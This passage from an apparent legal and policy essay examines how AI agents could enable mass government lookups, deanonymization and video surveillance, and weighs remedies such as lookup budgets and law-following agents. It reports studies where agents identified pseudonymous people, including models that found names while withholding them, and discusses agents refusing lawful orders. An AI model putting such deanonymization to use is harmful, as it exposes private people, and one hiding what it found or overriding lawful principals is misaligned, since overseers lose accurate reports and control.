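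Lawmakers could also require police to delete all sightings after a day, except those from cameras near a reported crime around the time it happened. An average camera cluster in Norfolk records fewer than 800 sightings in an hour. This rule would preserve the evidence for most robberies without keeping records of the whole city's travel, but it would fail for crimes reported after the sightings are deleted. Police would also need rules on the distance and length of time to cover.

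## AI agents that can look people up

Government agencies usually control access to their records by giving an employee a login, listing the purposes for which the employee may look someone up, and requiring a typed reason. The system logs each lookup, and a supervisor may later read a sample of the log. Norfolk's plate database works roughly like this, and so do much more secretive systems. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes the rules for Section 702, the part of FISA that lets the NSA gather foreigners' messages without individual warrants. Before searching those messages, analysts must have a foreign intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad, and record a justification based on facts.

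Rules like these apply to one lookup at a time and don't limit how many people an employee may look up. The time each lookup took kept the total down, as it did with Keeley's plate checks in 2003.

### One rule at two speeds

Suppose that a state lets its staff open any resident's vehicle, address and court records to look for unpaid fines and lapsed insurance. An officer needs five minutes to find the records, read them and type a reason. The state then runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, each of which does the same job in ten seconds. The numbers are illustrative:

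| | One officer | 1,000 agent processes |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Working time per day | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Checks per day | 96 | 8,640,000 |

The agents could check nearly as many people in one day as live in Virginia. The officer would need 90,000 working days, or about 360 years, to do the same. The database would receive 100 requests a second, which is not unusual for a large system. Every check has a permitted purpose and a truthful reason, so the agents follow the same rule as the officer.

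Auditing a sample of the log would not help, because each search would be proper and only the total number of searches has changed.

Mistakes also add up. If the agents confused one resident in 1,000 with someone else, they would produce 8,640 wrong results in a day. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 after AI wrongly linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

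A stricter rule could require facts about each person before a lookup, as Section 702 does. The Texas note argues that current AI systems probably could not meet this requirement, because they would have to give a reason before opening the protected records. But an agent with internet access could look for a reason elsewhere, and several recent experiments suggest that agents are good at finding information about people in public sources.

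### What language models can find out

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could name the people behind pseudonymous accounts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they could confirm because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent with web search a summary of what each person had written. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

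They also started with a known person and looked for an unknown account, as a stalker or a government might. For each of 987 LinkedIn profiles, their system searched for the matching account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set it to answer only if it was confident enough for 99 percent of its answers to be right, it found 45 percent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method. As with the location records in the Baltimore case, a larger crowd gave limited protection. With 90 percent of answers right, the system found 68 percent of accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. By a rough extrapolation, it would still find 27 percent among 100 million.

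People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that their system would still make few wrong guesses about other people. That matters for mass use, when most of the people an agency checks have no matching account to find. Suppose a share *m* of them do have one. The system finds a share *r* of these accounts and picks the wrong account for a share *w*. For people with no matching account, it wrongly picks one for a share *f*. The share of its answers that are right is then:

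*mr* / (*mr* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

The researchers estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could find about 9 percent of the matches with 90 percent of its answers right. That requires *f* to be at most about one in a million. But they tested only 5,000 people without a match, so even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true value could plausibly be several hundred times higher. If *f* were one in 10,000, only about 8 percent of the answers would be right. The study is good evidence that an agent can identify many people who have left enough clues, but weak evidence that anyone could run it on a whole population without misidentifying large numbers of people.

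Agents can also identify people without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents anonymized records, a second source with overlapping clues, and an ordinary analysis task. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers asked for an identification, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 cases. An employee with permission to analyze anonymized records could therefore end up with names without looking for them.

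The same researchers reproduced two privacy failures from the 2000s. In the first, Netflix customers had turned out to be identifiable from their film ratings. Given two slightly altered ratings from one customer and the anonymous records of 1,000 customers, GPT-5 picked the right record 79 percent of the time. The original method, designed by specialists for this task, was right 56 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 was right 53 percent of the time. The second failure was AOL's release of its users' search histories. From 40 histories that did not state who the user was, an agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had picked histories rich in clues, so ten in 40 is not a typical rate.

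*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026) tested newer models. Wen and Li wrote 822 fictional interviews based on the public details of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and asked models in 15 configurations to name the person behind each one. The five best configurations each named 47 to 48 percent correctly, and the fastest of those five took an average of 41 seconds per interview. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three open-weight models could name 15 to 28 percent of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

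Wen and Li then masked names, places and similar details, the usual remedy, in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of them, because ordinary phrases about someone's job and projects were enough. These results apply to people with a public presence online, and Wen and Li warn against treating them as an estimate for the population. But police rarely need to start from anonymous text. They already have names, addresses and vehicle records on file, and could use the same abilities to find out what a known person has written under other names.

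### The cost of watching video

Schneier (2026) notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that people can now ask an AI system questions about footage in plain language and get answers. Stanley of the ACLU asks readers to imagine police officers on every block around the clock, writing down what everyone wears and whom they are with. He writes that nobody wants to pay human officers to do this, but AI surveillance could be everywhere, and he calls for limits on it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that AI structurally favors mass surveillance.

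AI could make it much cheaper to watch a country's cameras. If a country had 50 million cameras and a model examined one picture from each every minute, at a hundredth of a cent per picture, it would examine 72 billion pictures a day for $7.2 million, or about $2.6 billion a year. Guards watching 50 screens each could do the same work only if a million of them were on duty at any moment. Examining one picture a second would cost 60 times as much as one a minute, but a tenfold fall in the price of AI would cut either cost by 90 percent. These figures are assumed, and they leave out the cost of getting the footage, much of which belongs to shops and homeowners. Even so, a national government could already afford to examine one picture a minute from each camera.

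### Whether a check that nobody reads is a search

In all these examples, software can examine everyone while officials read very little. As with geofence warrants, courts disagree about whether such a scan searches everyone in the database. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Kerr argues that the answer should depend mainly on the filter's settings and what they expose to human observation, not on how much data the filter scans.

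Suppose that the state's AI agents check 8.64 million residents and report that 300,000 have unpaid fines. Under Kerr's test, officials have learned who has unpaid fines and, by implication, who does not. Only the software has read everyone's court file. If the filter instead listed everyone who had visited a cancer clinic, the list might be much shorter but would expose something far more private.

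Kerr's approach avoids the problem that no judge could find probable cause for everyone in a database. It also fits the Supreme Court's 2005 ruling that police may have a dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop because the sniff reveals only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess.

*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the Harvard Law Review, compares data mining with drug dogs. In its example, an algorithm flags someone who has bought fertilizer and a large truck and emailed an address in Lebanon. An official reads the person's bank records, purchases and contacts, and finds that the person is a farmer who was asking an uncle for advice. Unlike a drug dog, the algorithm reacted to lawful behavior, so the alert itself reveals part of the farmer's private life. Kerr's test can account for this because an official has learned what the farmer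 did.

His test is harder to apply when software acts without telling anyone. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises Section 702, considered this in 2023. It allowed the NSA to have machines label and organize intercepted messages without treating the work as a query. But that permission ends when the system shows a message to a person or uses it for an investigation. The judges gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list with no human involved.

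The Texas note builds on this example to argue that privacy is at stake once information leaves the automated system in a form that someone can observe, such as a person being barred from a flight. For AI agents, this test works better than asking whether an official has read anything, because agents can act on what they find. According to the note, Kerr exempts AI queries from his analysis because people can't see how such systems reach their results.

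But even the note's version treats information inside the system as harmless, which Wen and Li's results give reason to doubt. When they instructed models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75 to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had found it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named nobody, although its searches had found the right name in 62 percent of the interviews. Neither test would count this as an intrusion, but if the agency keeps the agent's search record, any employee with access can read the name later. A legislature could require agents to delete such records at once, much as Bavaria's plate readers do when a plate doesn't match, but German judges would still count the check itself as an interference.

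Some critics think that privacy is the wrong thing to measure. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) discusses searches, such as some DNA matching, that are designed to tell police nothing about a person until that person very likely committed a crime. Such searches expose few innocent people, but the article warns that they endanger society because "they detect crime too well." *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* likewise urges courts to look beyond what officials observe and pay more attention to government power.

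Traffic law shows what these critics fear. A Texas deputy testified that there were thousands of reasons to stop a vehicle. If software recorded every violation, police could lawfully stop almost any driver they chose. They would gain a great deal of power over everyone without exposing any innocent person's secrets. The objection is persuasive for minor offenses that most people commit, but much weaker for murder, because few people commit it and victims' families gain from every case that police solve.

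Courts have barely begun to deal with AI in surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes a federal judge who wondered whether linking plate pictures to a larger network or enhancing them with AI would change the result. The judge thought such surveillance could become too intrusive at some point, then asked, "But when?" A federal appeals court that allowed a pole camera warned that using one for longer, or together with facial recognition or AI, might raise further concerns.

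### Limiting the total

The most direct remedy is to limit how many people an agency may check. Lermen and colleagues suggest rate limits on software access to user data, which are common on commercial websites. Limiting each officer to human speed would not be enough. If 500 officers each had an agent that could make 96 checks a day, they could check 48,000 people a day and cover a city of 240,000 in five days. The officers could always have done this in theory, but they had other work, and agents would let them use their full allowance every day.

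A cumulative budget avoids this by counting everyone an agency checks for one purpose. A legislature might allow checks on, say, 2,000 people per investigation and 100,000 per agency per year, with outside approval for more. Detectives could still look up witnesses, suspects and their cars without asking for approval. The budget would be too small for the state's plan to check every resident for unpaid fines, so officials would have to justify that plan openly.

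Kerr's objections to the mosaic theory apply to a budget of any size, and officers could get around one by splitting one investigation into ten. But unlike a limit that judges apply after the fact, a budget can be enforced by the database, which counts lookups and refuses any request that exceeds the limit. An officer then doesn't have to know what colleagues have already done. If two agencies use the same database, it can add their checks together, but it can't count lookups in another agency's files or in data that an agency has bought from a broker.

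Lawmakers would also have to say what counts against the budget. If the system counted queries, an officer could ask one question about a whole neighborhood. If it counted only the people whose records an officer sees, an agent could read millions of files and report five names. The system should therefore count everyone whose file an agent evaluates. If this rule covered hotlist alerts, they would use up the budget almost immediately, because the software compares every passing plate with the list. Exempting exact matching against a list of wanted people would solve this, as long as the law also controlled who could be put on the list.

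Another proposal is to require a warrant. In 2019 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reasoned that searching Section 702 data for an American must be reasonable in itself and suggested that it might need a warrant. The surveillance court disagrees because it thinks the program's other rules already protect Americans. The Texas note describes a warrant requirement for these searches as one of the most popular reforms before Congress. Such a requirement works well for looking up one person, but it would effectively ban looking up millions, because no judge could find probable cause for each of them.

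A judge could instead approve a bulk task as a whole, including which records the agents may read, what they may look for and what happens to the people they flag. The surveillance court already approves the rules for Section 702 rather than each target, but the FBI has repeatedly broken those rules. Approval would be more useful if the database also enforced the terms, for instance by stopping the agents once they reached the number of people the judge had approved.

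Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, recommend that agencies automating one stage of enforcement deliberately preserve some slowness and human discretion at other stages. They argue that people can judge the context of an offense better than machines, and that inefficiency protects the public from perfect enforcement of laws whose drafters expected some leniency.

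The effect of human review depends on whether it comes before or after the lookups. Suppose the agents flag 1 percent of the 8.64 million residents and an officer must spend a minute on each flag. The review takes 180 working days, which 180 officers could finish in one day. This protects some people from wrongful penalties, but the agents have still read everyone's file. If an officer must instead spend a minute approving each lookup beforehand, the same task takes 18,000 working days, so the agency would probably drop it. The delay would also slow a search for a missing child, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies. Officers might also approve requests without reading them, in which case the delay would protect nobody.

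AI developers can also limit what customers do with their models, as Anthropic tried to do with the Pentagon. Such limits might stop an individual stalker, but a government can choose another supplier or run an open-weight model itself. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can detect misuse, because identifying someone consists of ordinary steps such as summarizing text and ranking search results. A developer that sees each step separately has much the same difficulty as an auditor reading one log entry at a time.

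### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It defines agents as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. People use computers to commit crimes, so such agents could too. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before giving agents official power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to.

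Such agents could prevent a good deal of abuse. If an officer asked one to look up a former partner, it would refuse if it could tell that the stated purpose was false. Agents could also supervise past searches, because the speed that makes mass surveillance practical would make checking those searches practical too. Norfolk's police said that checking whether officers had entered real case numbers would take too long. At ten seconds each, 1,000 agents could check all 230,000 searches in Norfolk's log in less than 40 minutes, if the department gave them access to its case files.

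But if the law permits all the checks taken together, an agent that follows the law has no legal reason to refuse. The state's agents were each asked to run a series of lawful checks, and they did. Training them to follow the law more carefully would not make them refuse, because the law sets no limit on the total.

The proposal would work better if the legislature set a limit, but the agents would also need a shared count to obey it. Suppose a statute required a judge's approval to check more than 100,000 people. Each of the 1,000 processes checks 8,640 people in a day, so none would reach the limit alone. A budget in the database would provide the shared count. A law-following agent could then refuse to help an officer evade the budget by inventing a new case.

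Unsettled law is another difficulty. After the October ruling in Tulsa, an agent working for police in Oklahoma might refuse to look up a month of plate sightings without a warrant. An agent in Alabama, where a federal judge has rejected that ruling's reasoning, might run the search. If agents followed each agency's lawyers, they would be no more cautious than the lawyers. If they relied on their own interpretation, their developers would in effect be deciding constitutional questions. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) also examines whether it is technically feasible to make agents obey the law.

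### Fewer people who can say no

Human officials sometimes refuse lawful orders that they think are wrong. They can also resign, complain to a superior or tell a journalist. *Liberty by Design* argues that governments and armies need people to function, so their leaders can't do things that too many of those people reject. Most soldiers, for example, would refuse to fire on civilians. If machines do the work, the leaders no longer need those people's cooperation.

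Mass surveillance used to require a large staff. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million. Since so many people did the work, we cannot rely on officials to refuse it. But a large staff costs money, and any member may leak its secrets. The public learned of the NSA's phone records program in 2013 because one contractor, Edward Snowden, gave documents to reporters.

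In the unpaid fines example, the state would have needed 90,000 officers to check 8.64 million people in a day. With agents, one official could give the order and a few technicians could keep the system running. If the order were to list everyone who had attended a protest, far fewer people would be in a position to object.

Developers could train agents to refuse lawful orders that seem wrong. This would restore some resistance, but it would also give a company influence over what the government can do, which was Hegseth's complaint against Anthropic. The agents would probably also share the same weaknesses, so an official who found a way to persuade one could persuade all 1,000, whereas 90,000 officers would not all give in to the same argument.

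A legislature could instead require several named officials to approve any bulk task, protect them if they refuse, and have the database notify an outside inspector whenever an agency exceeds its budget. Several officials are much easier to pressure than thousands, but each would know about the task and could report it.
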